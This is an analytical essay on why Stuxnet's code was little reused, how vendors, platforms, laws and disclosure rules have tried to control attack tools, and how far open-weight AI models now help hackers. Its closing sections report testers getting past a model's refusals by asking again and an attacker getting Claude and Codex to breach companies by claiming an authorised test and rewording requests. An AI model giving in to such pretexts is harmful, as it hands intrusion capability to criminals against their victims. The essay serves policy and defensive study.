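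The partly decompiled code that Anonymous published in February 2011 added little to this. Michael Gregg of the security firm Superior Solutions compared it to a cookbook and told Fox News he wouldn't be surprised if something came of it within weeks. Dave Aitel, head of the security company Immunity, called the code "essentially incomprehensible". Five years later, Dark Reading reported in *Shades Of Stuxnet Spotted In Newly Found ICS/SCADA Malware* that no similar attack on industrial systems had come to light.

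Some websites have claimed to offer Stuxnet's source code, but Liam O'Murchu, who worked on the Symantec analysis, warned people not to believe them, according to the software company Synopsys. Analysts had reconstructed the code of only one driver, a very small part of the worm. But O'Murchu also said his team had needed only three to six months to work out about 99% of what the program did. Outsiders therefore had working copies and a thorough published explanation, but not the source code.

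### The part that spread

In a 2011 article, Langner argued that most of Stuxnet would be useful to other attackers. He sorted its exploits into four classes and thought only the fourth was mostly specific to Stuxnet's target.

| Class of exploit | What it did | Where else it could work, according to Langner | Known reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Got into computers and spread between them | Any computer without the fixes | Very common |
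| Siemens software | Took over programs used to set up and monitor controllers | Any site using the same programs | No well-known case |
| Siemens controllers | Added hidden code and faked the readings | Any plant with the same two series of controllers | Irongate imitated the idea |
| Physical process | Damaged centrifuges | Few places, though others could learn from the method | None known |

The most widely reused exploit took advantage of how Windows handled shortcuts. Opening a folder that contained a specially made shortcut was enough to start a malicious program, so a USB stick could infect a computer that had no internet connection.

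According to Falliere and colleagues, a version of the Trojan Zlob exploited this flaw in November 2008, 16 months before the first known version of Stuxnet that did. Few people seem to have noticed the flaw until a security firm reported Stuxnet in June 2010. By July, the worm Sality was spreading through it, according to Kaspersky Lab's *The echo of Stuxnet*. Microsoft issued its fix on 2 August. Langner wrote in 2011 that Stuxnet's Windows exploits were already in Metasploit and Canvas, a commercial testing tool from Aitel's company.

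Between November 2013 and June 2014, Kaspersky's products detected exploits for the shortcut flaw more than 50 million times, on more than 19 million computers. About 64% of the detections came from Windows XP, by then an old system, and 42% came from Vietnam. These numbers greatly overstate the number of attacks. Kaspersky Lab's *The 0-day Vulnerability exploited by Stuxnet still threatens users* (2014) explained that a worm on a neglected server keeps making malicious shortcuts in shared folders, and that each click by a protected user counts as a detection. Kaspersky could not separate these detections from real attacks.

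The flaw remained at the top of Kaspersky's list for years. It accounted for 27% of the exploits that users encountered in 2015 and 25% in 2016, according to Threatpost, a security news site. Kaspersky again suspected worms that kept copying themselves. The original fix was also incomplete, and Microsoft issued another five years later. The exploit's long life is better evidence of old worms persisting on badly maintained computers than of new attackers choosing to use it.

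Flame and Gauss, two spying programs, also used the shortcut flaw, but probably because a group of state developers was reusing its own material. Researchers have found common features in Stuxnet, Flame and another spying program, Duqu, and Morton treats the three as parts of one covert American campaign against Iran. Researchers have also linked Gauss to Flame's developers.

### Why nobody reused the rest

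No known attacker has reused either of Stuxnet's two methods of breaking centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. The older, more complicated method interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The later one changed the speed of their rotors. Stuxnet also gave the plant's operators false readings so they would not notice the sabotage.

The easiest explanation to rule out is that fixes made the sabotage code useless. Within seven weeks of the first report, Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet used to spread. But the controller exploits mostly relied on normal product features, and Langner wrote in 2013 that Siemens still had not changed several of them. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, respond to the common argument that an attack program works only once because victims then fix the flaw. They point out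 that victims must first detect the attack, find the flaw, and create and install the fix. Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, argues that such weapons lose effectiveness at different speeds, depending partly on the kind of flaw and payload and partly on the attackers and defenders.

The attack did lose its surprise, however. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets remarked that Iranian engineers whose centrifuges started breaking now would immediately suspect hackers. In Stuxnet's time, some engineers reportedly lost their jobs because their superiors blamed them for the failures. Losing the surprise matters a lot to an attacker who wants to stay hidden for years, but much less to one who wants the victim to know.

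The lack of source code explains somewhat more, since it made the sabotage routines harder to change. But Sality's developers didn't have Stuxnet's source code either, and they exploited the shortcut flaw within weeks. The criminals and states that used EternalBlue also had only a finished program. Langner compared Stuxnet with the first atomic bomb, which took a genius to design but only competent engineers to copy, and added that copying Stuxnet would require no scarce material such as uranium. O'Murchu's estimate that his team understood 99% of the code supports Langner, since a capable team could have written its own version from the analysis.

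The centrifuge routines were closely tailored to the plant, which is a good reason why nobody reused them. But that doesn't explain why nobody reused the controller exploits, which could work in any factory or power station with the same Siemens models. Langner thinks an attacker could use them to cause crude but serious disruption without inside knowledge of the site.

### Engineers, spies and a copy of the plant

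The need for detailed knowledge of the plant was probably the biggest obstacle to copying the whole attack. Each controller is set up differently, so Falliere and colleagues thought the attackers must have obtained the plant's design documents and built a copy of its control equipment for testing. They guessed that five to ten core developers had worked on Stuxnet for about six months, along with testers and managers. Synopsys cites Kaspersky's higher estimate of ten programmers working for two to three years.

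Neither figure includes most of the physical testing. Langner concluded that the attackers must have had a group of working centrifuges containing uranium gas, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges quite differently. Smeets also described the United States and Israel building a replica of the installation with centrifuges that had belonged to Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

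Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, described the knowledge problem more generally in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Much of what engineers know about running an industrial system is tacit, meaning they share it without writing it down. A hacker cannot steal it from a computer, so the attacker needs human spies, which is expensive and risky. The settings and methods used to control pressure in Iran's centrifuges were tacit in this way. Slayton thought that Stuxnet had probably cost its makers far more than it cost Iran, and that intelligence was the main expense.

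If she is right, a published copy of Stuxnet leaves out most of what made it work. The code contains the results of the attackers' research on Natanz, but somebody attacking a different plant would have to do similar research on that plant.

Langner agreed that criminals and terrorists couldn't build a copy of a secret enrichment plant, but he didn't think they would need one. He estimated that well over half of the development cost had gone into disguising the damage as ordinary breakdowns, and an attacker who didn't mind being noticed could skip that work. Power stations and chemical plants mostly use standard equipment from a few makers, so an engineer who knows one plant knows a good deal about many others. Such engineers are often badly paid and could be hired. An attacker could also use a less reliable program against many sites at once. Once a skilled person had written the exploits,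 others could package them in software that took little skill to use.

Langner's argument plausibly describes what attackers could do, but it has been a poor forecast. He wrote in 2013 that attacks inspired by Stuxnet would "almost definitely occur", and admitted that he could not explain why none had happened yet.

Slayton and Langner disagree partly because Slayton was mostly writing about attacks with precise physical effects, and Langner about cruder attacks on easier targets. Smeets compared the cruder kind to stealing a handbag from any parked car on a dark street, which takes a hammer, and the precise kind to stealing one from a particular moving car at 2 pm, which takes planning, information and probably several people. EternalBlue was useful for cruder attacks, and Stuxnet's centrifuge code only for precise ones.

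### Who would have wanted it?

Criminals had little reason to try even the cruder version. As Smeets described the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, a ransomware gang disrupted the billing system but never reached the equipment that ran the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it could no longer bill its customers and partly to stop the malware from spreading. Most gangs can demand a ransom for office computers without learning how to operate industrial equipment.

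This explanation is hard to test directly, because criminals don't usually say which attacks they considered unprofitable. But it fits the other evidence. Criminals quickly adopted the shortcut exploit, which helped them spread malware they already had, whereas the controller exploits didn't help with anything they were already doing.

States had more reason to want sabotage code. But a state that wants to damage a particular plant needs code written for that plant, and a state that can get the information needed to write it can probably write it too. Many governments have also been cautious. Smeets noticed that many countries had set up military hacking units but relatively few had carried out disruptive operations. Some of these units are legally allowed to operate only in wartime, which makes it hard for them to train and keep skilled people.

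Stuxnet's results may also have failed to impress potential imitators. Slayton put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at under three months, Synopsys at 18 months or more, and Langner at two years. These estimates differ so much that it is hard to say whether copying the attack would have looked worthwhile. Langner argued that the attackers had deliberately kept the damage low. Iran also kept at least one spare centrifuge for every two it had running, so destroying all the running ones at once might not have achieved much more.

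### Irongate, Industroyer and Triton

Irongate is the program that most resembles a copy of Stuxnet. Homan, McBride and Caldwell (2016) reported in *Irongate ICS Malware* that their team at FireEye found it in late 2015 while searching VirusTotal for something else. Like Stuxnet, it placed itself between a controller and its monitoring software to hide what was happening from operators. But it targeted one process in a simulated Siemens system. Siemens confirmed that it would not work on real systems, according to SC Magazine, and McBride thought that somebody had been "playing with" the concept of Stuxnet.

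Robert M. Lee, an industrial security specialist who reviewed FireEye's findings before publication, agreed that Irongate was neither technically advanced nor an active threat. Bonderud (2016), writing for IBM, reported that similar code had appeared on an engineering blog two years earlier. If Irongate's author copied any code, it may well have come from that blog. Irongate is evidence that somebody was interested in Stuxnet's idea, but not that Stuxnet's code was useful.

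Industroyer and Triton, two later pieces of malware used to attack industrial systems, are not known to contain code from Stuxnet. Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016 by sending switching commands in the power grid's ordinary communication protocols. Triton, discovered in 2017 after an attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted Schneider Electric safety controllers, which are meant to shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. Stuxnet's controller code would not have helped against either target because it works only on two series of Siemens controllers.

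The attackers' identities also fit the knowledge explanation. Researchers attribute Industroyer to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. Smeets noted that Sandworm had improved its methods as it came to understand Ukraine's grid, experience that others can't get by downloading code. The US government has linked Triton to a Russian state research institute.

Langner's prediction of ready-made attack software came closer to being right in April 2022, when US agencies warned about a new toolkit, now known as Pipedream, that could attack controllers from more than one manufacturer. It was not a version of Stuxnet. Security companies found it before anyone was known to have used it for sabotage, and they thought a state had probably built it.

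The makers of these programs may still have learned from Stuxnet that malware can damage industrial equipment. Copied ideas are much harder for analysts to detect than copied code. Langner was mainly worried about attackers copying techniques, so the lack of shared code doesn't refute him. It does show that the later attacks didn't depend on having Stuxnet's files.

Synopsys reported that Iranian officials have also claimed to have stopped a more advanced version of Stuxnet, which they blamed on Israel. Even if the claim is true, it would be another case of a suspected original maker using its own work, not of someone else reusing it.

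### How much one case can show

Political scientists have drawn broader conclusions from Stuxnet. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued that turning malware into a working weapon is so complicated that cyber warfare slightly strengthens powerful states against weak ones, contrary to the popular view that it mainly helps the weak. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton argued that attackers have less of an advantage against physical infrastructure than against information networks.

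Stuxnet is an extreme case to base such claims on. ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, published a review of Slayton's article that described Stuxnet as an enormous operation against an isolated, well-protected plant whose defences were fairly cheap. The reviewer thought it more useful to ask what such attacks achieve than to compare what each side spent. An attack on a poorly protected water company would cost much less, and Slayton warned against generalising about all cyberattacks.

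Smeets ranked people first and exploits last among the things a military hacking force needs, but he accepted that exploits can sometimes matter a great deal. WannaCry and NotPetya probably could not have spread as far without the leaked American tools. Stuxnet's limited reuse therefore does not show that stolen or captured state tools are usually harmless.

Stuxnet's shortcut exploit and centrifuge routines became public in the same worm at about the same time, so differences in publicity or in access to source code cannot easily explain why attackers used the exploit and ignored the routines. But the exploit was simpler, worked on far more machines and was more useful for making money. One case is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

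Somebody may also have reused more of Stuxnet without anyone finding out. Smeets pointed out that security companies mostly see attacks on their own clients, who are mainly in the West, and publish little about operations by Western states. Industrial malware can also go unnoticed even after it is uploaded for scanning. Irongate's samples reached VirusTotal in 2014, and none of the antivirus products there flagged them as malicious.

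## Attempts to control who gets an attack tool

Most attack tools are easier to reuse than Stuxnet's sabotage code, so people have tried to limit who gets them. Companies have vetted buyers, websites have removed exploits, governments have passed laws, and researchers have delayed publication.

### Vetted buyers and cracked copies

Cobalt Strike is the best-documented example of a tool sold only to approved buyers. Fortra, which sells it, says it screens every order and trial request for signs of deception and considers whether the buyer has a plausible use for it. It checks foreign buyers against US government lists of banned parties and reports all export sales to the government. Trial copies are worse at evading defences, and the licensed product adds a customer identifier to the files it generates. The price also discourages casual users. According to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*,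 new licences start at $3,540 per user per year.

These checks did stop some people. On the Cobalt Strike website, the program's creator described a trial request from a detective in a small American town. It came from a real police address, but he refused because he couldn't see why such a small department would need the product. A few days later he received an oddly written message from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". He concluded that somebody had broken into the department, possibly through its photocopier, and phoned to warn them.

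Vetting buyers does not stop people from using copies that have already leaked. Cobalt Strike was released in 2012, and the UK's National Crime Agency says that criminals have been downloading pirated versions since the mid-2010s, so the vendor's checks kept it from them for only a few years. The agency adds that criminals needed little skill or money, partly because the legal version comes with free training guides and videos, which the vendor did not restrict.

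MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, says trial copies are one likely source of leaks. It sells at least three licences at a time, which rules out individuals and makes vetting easier. A cracked version of Brute Ratel, another commercial framework, appeared on underground forums in 2022, as had happened with Cobalt Strike.

Criminals made heavy use of cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft linked the ransomware families involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, the intruders took over more than 80% of its IT system. Cobalt Strike (2021) had accepted that somebody would "inevitably" misuse the product occasionally, but in hindsight this seriously understated the extent of the misuse.

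The restrictions also made work harder for some defenders. Trellix's *Cracking Cobalt Strike* complains that the previous owners restricted purchases by security companies, while criminals had cracked copies to practise with. Trellix is a security company and so has an interest, but the complaint is plausible. Cobalt Strike's creator also refused informal requests for customer records, to protect his customers. An investigator who found a customer identifier in an attack would therefore have needed a court order or similar legal process to learn whose it was.

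### Going after the servers

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, to disrupt the servers that criminals used to run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Its Beacon program runs on infected computers and takes orders from such a server, so taking the server offline cuts the criminals off from those computers without anyone having to find or delete the cracked copies. In *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals*, Health-ISAC wrote that Microsoft could also take over internet addresses and domain names, and predicted that this would strain the criminals' resources but not stop them.

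Police followed in June 2024 with a week-long operation led by the National Crime Agency. They and their partners reported 690 Cobalt Strike servers to 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. The operation had taken two and a half years to prepare.

In March 2025, Fortra announced that unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% over two years. By then it had also seized more than 200 domain names and cut the average time between finding a server and taking it offline to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

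Figures from Spamhaus, which tracks criminal servers, do not show such a steep fall in that period. The table combines four editions of Spamhaus' half-yearly report, starting with *Botnet Threat Update* (2024). Sliver is the free alternative whose use Bridewell also found to be growing.

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
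| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

The number of Cobalt Strike servers rose by 12% in the six months after the police operation, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025), and rose again in the next six months. In the first half of 2025 it was only 27% lower than in the second half of 2023.

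Both companies could still be right. Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over six months, and faster takedowns can raise that number. A criminal who runs one server at a time needs only one in six months if it stays up throughout, but 13 if each lasts two weeks. Fortra may have counted copies running at a given time, but it doesn't explain its method. Fortra's two-year period also began in early 2023, before the first period in the table.

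The large fall came in 2026, when Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) found 68% fewer Cobalt Strike servers than in the previous six months, the steepest drop Spamhaus has recorded. The report does not establish whether disruption or a change of tools was responsible. A change on Chinese networks could also explain a good part of the drop, since about 44% of the Cobalt Strike servers that Trellix tracked were in China, and the number of criminal servers of all kinds that Spamhaus found there fell by 58%. The previous figure may also have been unusually high, since Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a brief jump in December 2025 from the networks of one newly established company.

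Attackers had other tools to switch to, as Beacon's falling share of break-ins also suggests. Sliver gained about 1,100 servers in the first half of 2026, while Cobalt Strike lost about 2,300. Including Havoc and DeimosC2, the number of servers running the testing frameworks in Spamhaus's top 20 fell by 22%, less than the 30% fall in criminal servers overall.

The move to Sliver also weakens the legal method. Microsoft and Fortra based part of their case on copyright, because the criminals were running altered, unlicensed copies of software. Sliver is open source, so anyone may copy it and there are no pirated versions to sue over. Police can still take down servers used for crime, but Sliver's developers have no customers to vet and no licence fees to protect.

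### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Researchers publish much of their code on a few websites, which gives those sites some control over it. The largest is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In early March 2021 Microsoft released emergency fixes for four zero-days in Exchange, its email server software, which Chinese state-linked hackers were already exploiting. On 10 March the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of them. GitHub removed it within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

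Jang said he had deliberately published code that would crash, though Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) reported that it needed only slight changes to work. CyberScoop reported that some analysts feared the code would help criminals who had not yet joined the attacks. GitHub told Jang that he had broken its acceptable use policies.

Many researchers were angry. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had removed code aimed at its own product after issuing a fix, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Others threatened to take their work off GitHub. Microsoft had published or supported much research on flaws in other companies' software, so the suspicion of a double standard was understandable, even if GitHub had acted only because thousands of servers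 were under attack.

GitHub's removal of the exploit probably did little good or harm. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) noted that copies were still available on other sites, including GitLab. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argued that the removal had kept defenders from studying the code while attackers carried on, but also that it was foolish to think nobody could still get it. These points are hard to reconcile, because defenders could use the other copies too. Still, the delay in finding another copy may have mattered to defenders trying to write detection rules that week.

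GitHub asked for comments on a new policy in April and announced the result in June. The policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, allows dual-use code, which has both legitimate and criminal uses, and GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well. The policy bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malware to victims or running control servers. According to Techzine, GitHub can still restrict dual-use code as a last resort when people are abusing it widely and actively. It would put the code behind a login, or remove it if that was impossible, and tell the owner what it had done.

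This policy protects researchers more than potential victims. It would probably have protected Jang, since the attackers were not relying on his code. But GitHub mostly acts after abuse has begun, when attackers may already have their own copies.

### Criminal law and export controls

In August 2007, Germany made it a crime to prepare to spy on or intercept other people's data by producing, obtaining or distributing a program intended for that purpose. Security professionals pointed out that they used the same programs as criminals, and some took exploits or tools off their websites for fear of prosecution.

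In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the law because the complainants were not at risk of prosecution. It said that the law covered only programs whose makers meant them for crime, not programs that could merely be misused. Someone who obtained real malware for an authorised test would also lack the necessary criminal intent. The ruling reassured researchers, but it meant that the law hardly applied to the offensive security tools that had caused the argument. There seems to be no good evidence that the law reduced crime, and people in Germany could still download the tools from servers abroad.

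Export controls were aimed at companies selling surveillance software to repressive governments. In December 2013, the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, added controls related to "intrusion software". This term means software designed to get past a computer's defences and take data or change how programs run. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Each country then had to write its own rules.

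The United States published a draft rule on 20 May 2015. Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explained why researchers were alarmed. Under US law, showing source code to a foreign national counts as an export, and even a conversation can. An American who found a flaw might therefore have needed a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague, or to the foreign company that had to fix it. Freely available information was exempt, so the rule could have made it legally easier to publish an exploit than to report it privately.

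After hundreds of mostly critical comments, the US government withdrew the draft and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the members of the arrangement exempted information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks, and the US rule that took effect in March 2022 included these exemptions. Before that, the clearest sign of harm to research was HP's withdrawal from a 2015 hacking contest in Tokyo because the controls were difficult to comply with.

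Any effect of export licensing on ordinary crime is hard to find, because criminals don't apply for licences and free tools are largely exempt. Licensing also doesn't protect an exporter's code from theft. In July 2015 an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. The files included exploits for unfixed flaws in Adobe Flash, a program then found on most computers, and criminals were using the exploits within days.

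### Waiting before publication

Researchers have accepted delay more readily than any other control, probably because they still get to publish eventually. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the maker and they agree when to announce it. A fixed deadline addresses the old complaint that makers would otherwise take years to fix flaws. CERT's standard period has been 45 days since 2000, and Google's Project Zero adopted 90 days in 2014.

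Since 2021 Project Zero has usually held back the details for 30 days after a fix, if the maker issues it before the deadline, so that people have time to install it. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days to fix it. In July 2025 the team began announcing the affected product and the deadline within a week of each report, without technical details. It hoped this would help companies that build on other people's software prepare their own updates.

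There is some evidence that the deadlines work. Project Zero reported that in 2021 makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it had told them about, down from about 80 three years earlier. However, there was no comparison group, and makers may have hurried because Google was watching. The extra 30 days should help too, because organisations take about a month to fix half of their vulnerable machines.

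The extra time helps only if attackers wait for publication. By 2026 they often don't need to, since a fix or even a hint can be enough for someone with a good AI model to write an exploit. Waiting is still useful against attackers without the skill or tools to do this, but how quickly the maker responds now matters more than how long the researcher delays publishing. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also puts pressure on makers by requiring them, from 11 September 2026, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

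Nobody can force researchers to wait, and some don't, like the one Poireault interviewed. News of a flaw can also leak, as it did before PHP's emergency fixes.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Did it slow attackers? | Did it burden defenders? | Could it work after copies escaped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted sale | For a few years | Yes, some security firms had trouble buying the tool | No |
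| Action against servers | Probably, though many changed tools | Very little | Yes, for tools that need a server |
| Removal by GitHub | No sign of it | Slightly | No |
| German law | No good evidence | Yes, until the 2009 ruling | No |
| Export controls | No good evidence for criminals | Yes, especially under the 2015 US draft | No |
| Delayed publication | Probably, when owners install fixes | Slightly, while they wait for details | Only through the fix |

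Server takedowns are the hardest of these controls to judge. A criminal who has to replace a server every two weeks loses time and money, but it is hard to tell how many attacks this prevents. The burden on defenders is also hard to measure, because nobody records the research that people decided not to do.

Two controls kept working without anyone having to recover the escaped copies. Police and companies removed the servers that the stolen program needed, and vendors fixed the flaws that the published exploits relied on. Neither does much against Mimikatz, which runs on a computer the attacker already controls and doesn't need an outside server. Microsoft's best response was to add protections such as Credential Guard to Windows, which took years and helped only the organisations that turned them on.

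## What open-weight models now add for attackers and defenders

Microsoft could protect Windows against Mimikatz because Mimikatz does one kind of thing. An AI model can read code, look for flaws, write exploits and operate other people's attack tools, so no single fix stops it. But attackers can also use closed models, which run only on their developers' servers and are generally stronger. An open-weight model adds something for attackers only if it is cheaper, harder to monitor or less restricted than a closed one, or if they can't access a closed one.

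### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated how many months the best open models were behind the best closed ones at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the testers looked for a closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and counted the time between their release dates.

They used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. They rated 18 of these as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight as needing an expert with at least ten years in the field. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. In one range, The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a small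 corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which might take a human expert 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a closed model five months older. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

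The summary leaves out V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest hacking models even when it was released. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the strongest models on long attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

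| Open model | Test | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Internal government tests | 6 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

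An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much weaker. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 matched models from just before those jumps, so it was only four months behind but much weaker than the two new models. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

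### Kimi K3 and after

The next open model tested was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. Open-weight models were therefore about three months behind closed ones if a single success counts, but further behind if the model has to succeed reliably.

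An attacker can make up for some unreliability by trying again. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, independent of the others, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten tries gives only a very rough estimate, and The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-monitored network, the first few failures might get the attacker thrown out.

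Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With credit for partial progress, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage, at which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve one of the firm's long attack scenarios, but it solved none of the challenges on real targets.

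GLM-5.3 has since produced working browser exploits. Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish the code for a fix some time before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 was tested on Firefox and Kimi K3 on Chrome, the results don't show how much better GLM-5.3 is. Still, anyone with about $1,000 and enough skill to set up an open model can now work back from a fix to an exploit, the method Litchfield described in 2003.

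In December the institute reported that two closed models from OpenAI had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, one of them should be able to solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

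The testers switched off safeguards that the closed models' public versions keep, so a criminal can't simply buy all the ability these results describe. Someone using an open model, however, can get nearly all of its measured ability. If the safeguards on closed models work, the best open model may be the most capable hacking assistant that a criminal can easily use, even though it is months behind the best closed models.

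### Safeguards and price

Developers of closed models can monitor how people use them, block dangerous requests and ban users. Developers of open models mostly have to rely on training the models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can usually undo that training.

The government testers did not have to go that far. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past its refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Criminals on Russian-language forums were also discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's restrictions, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

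The strongest open-weight models are hard to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most attackers would have to rent machines, or pay a hosting company that could notice what they were doing and cut them off. Smaller open models run on a single good computer but are usually weaker.

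Open models are also cheaper. On the short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a second comparison, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use advertised prices and leave out harder tasks, on which a weaker model may waste many attempts. The saving probably matters little to a gang attacking one large company, since $12.50 is trivial next to a ransom. It matters more to someone trying thousands of targets, most of which will yield nothing. Other criminals use stolen access to closed models, so the list price doesn't affect them.

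### What novices can do

The research organisation RAND first studied whether AI helps unskilled people hack by giving them chatbots with the best models of August 2025. Participants had eight hours to attempt Capture the Flag challenges, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The chatbots produced no statistically significant improvement, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among those with some security background.

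In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues tried the same challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. They used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and wrote simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers did little except deal with programs that had got stuck.

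This is a large change in less than a year, but the two studies differ in several ways. The models were newer, and they acted directly, while a chatbot only gives advice that its user has to carry out. We can't tell from the results which difference mattered more. Sperisen and colleagues did not repeat the trial with real novices, who might have trouble installing the program or fail to notice that it had stopped working. In one case a model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so at least one of the results may look easier to achieve than it would have been on a fresh system.

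The retest used closed models, but GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the institute's short tasks, so an open model could probably solve many of RAND's challenges too. However, those challenges, like the ranges, had no defenders.

A real case from the same month is better evidence about unskilled attackers. Researchers at OALABS obtained records that an attacker had left on a hacked server, where he was running Claude Code and OpenAI's similar program, Codex, both with closed models. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reported that the records covered more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker was careless enough to edit his own CV on the server. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude found the exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data.

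The safeguards barely slowed the attacker down. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that OpenAI's model flagged one request across all his sessions and Claude flagged nine. He told the models that he was carrying out an authorised test, and he reworded his requests when they objected. Uren argues that nobody can tell a tester from a criminal without knowing who they are and what they have permission to do, because the technical work is the same.

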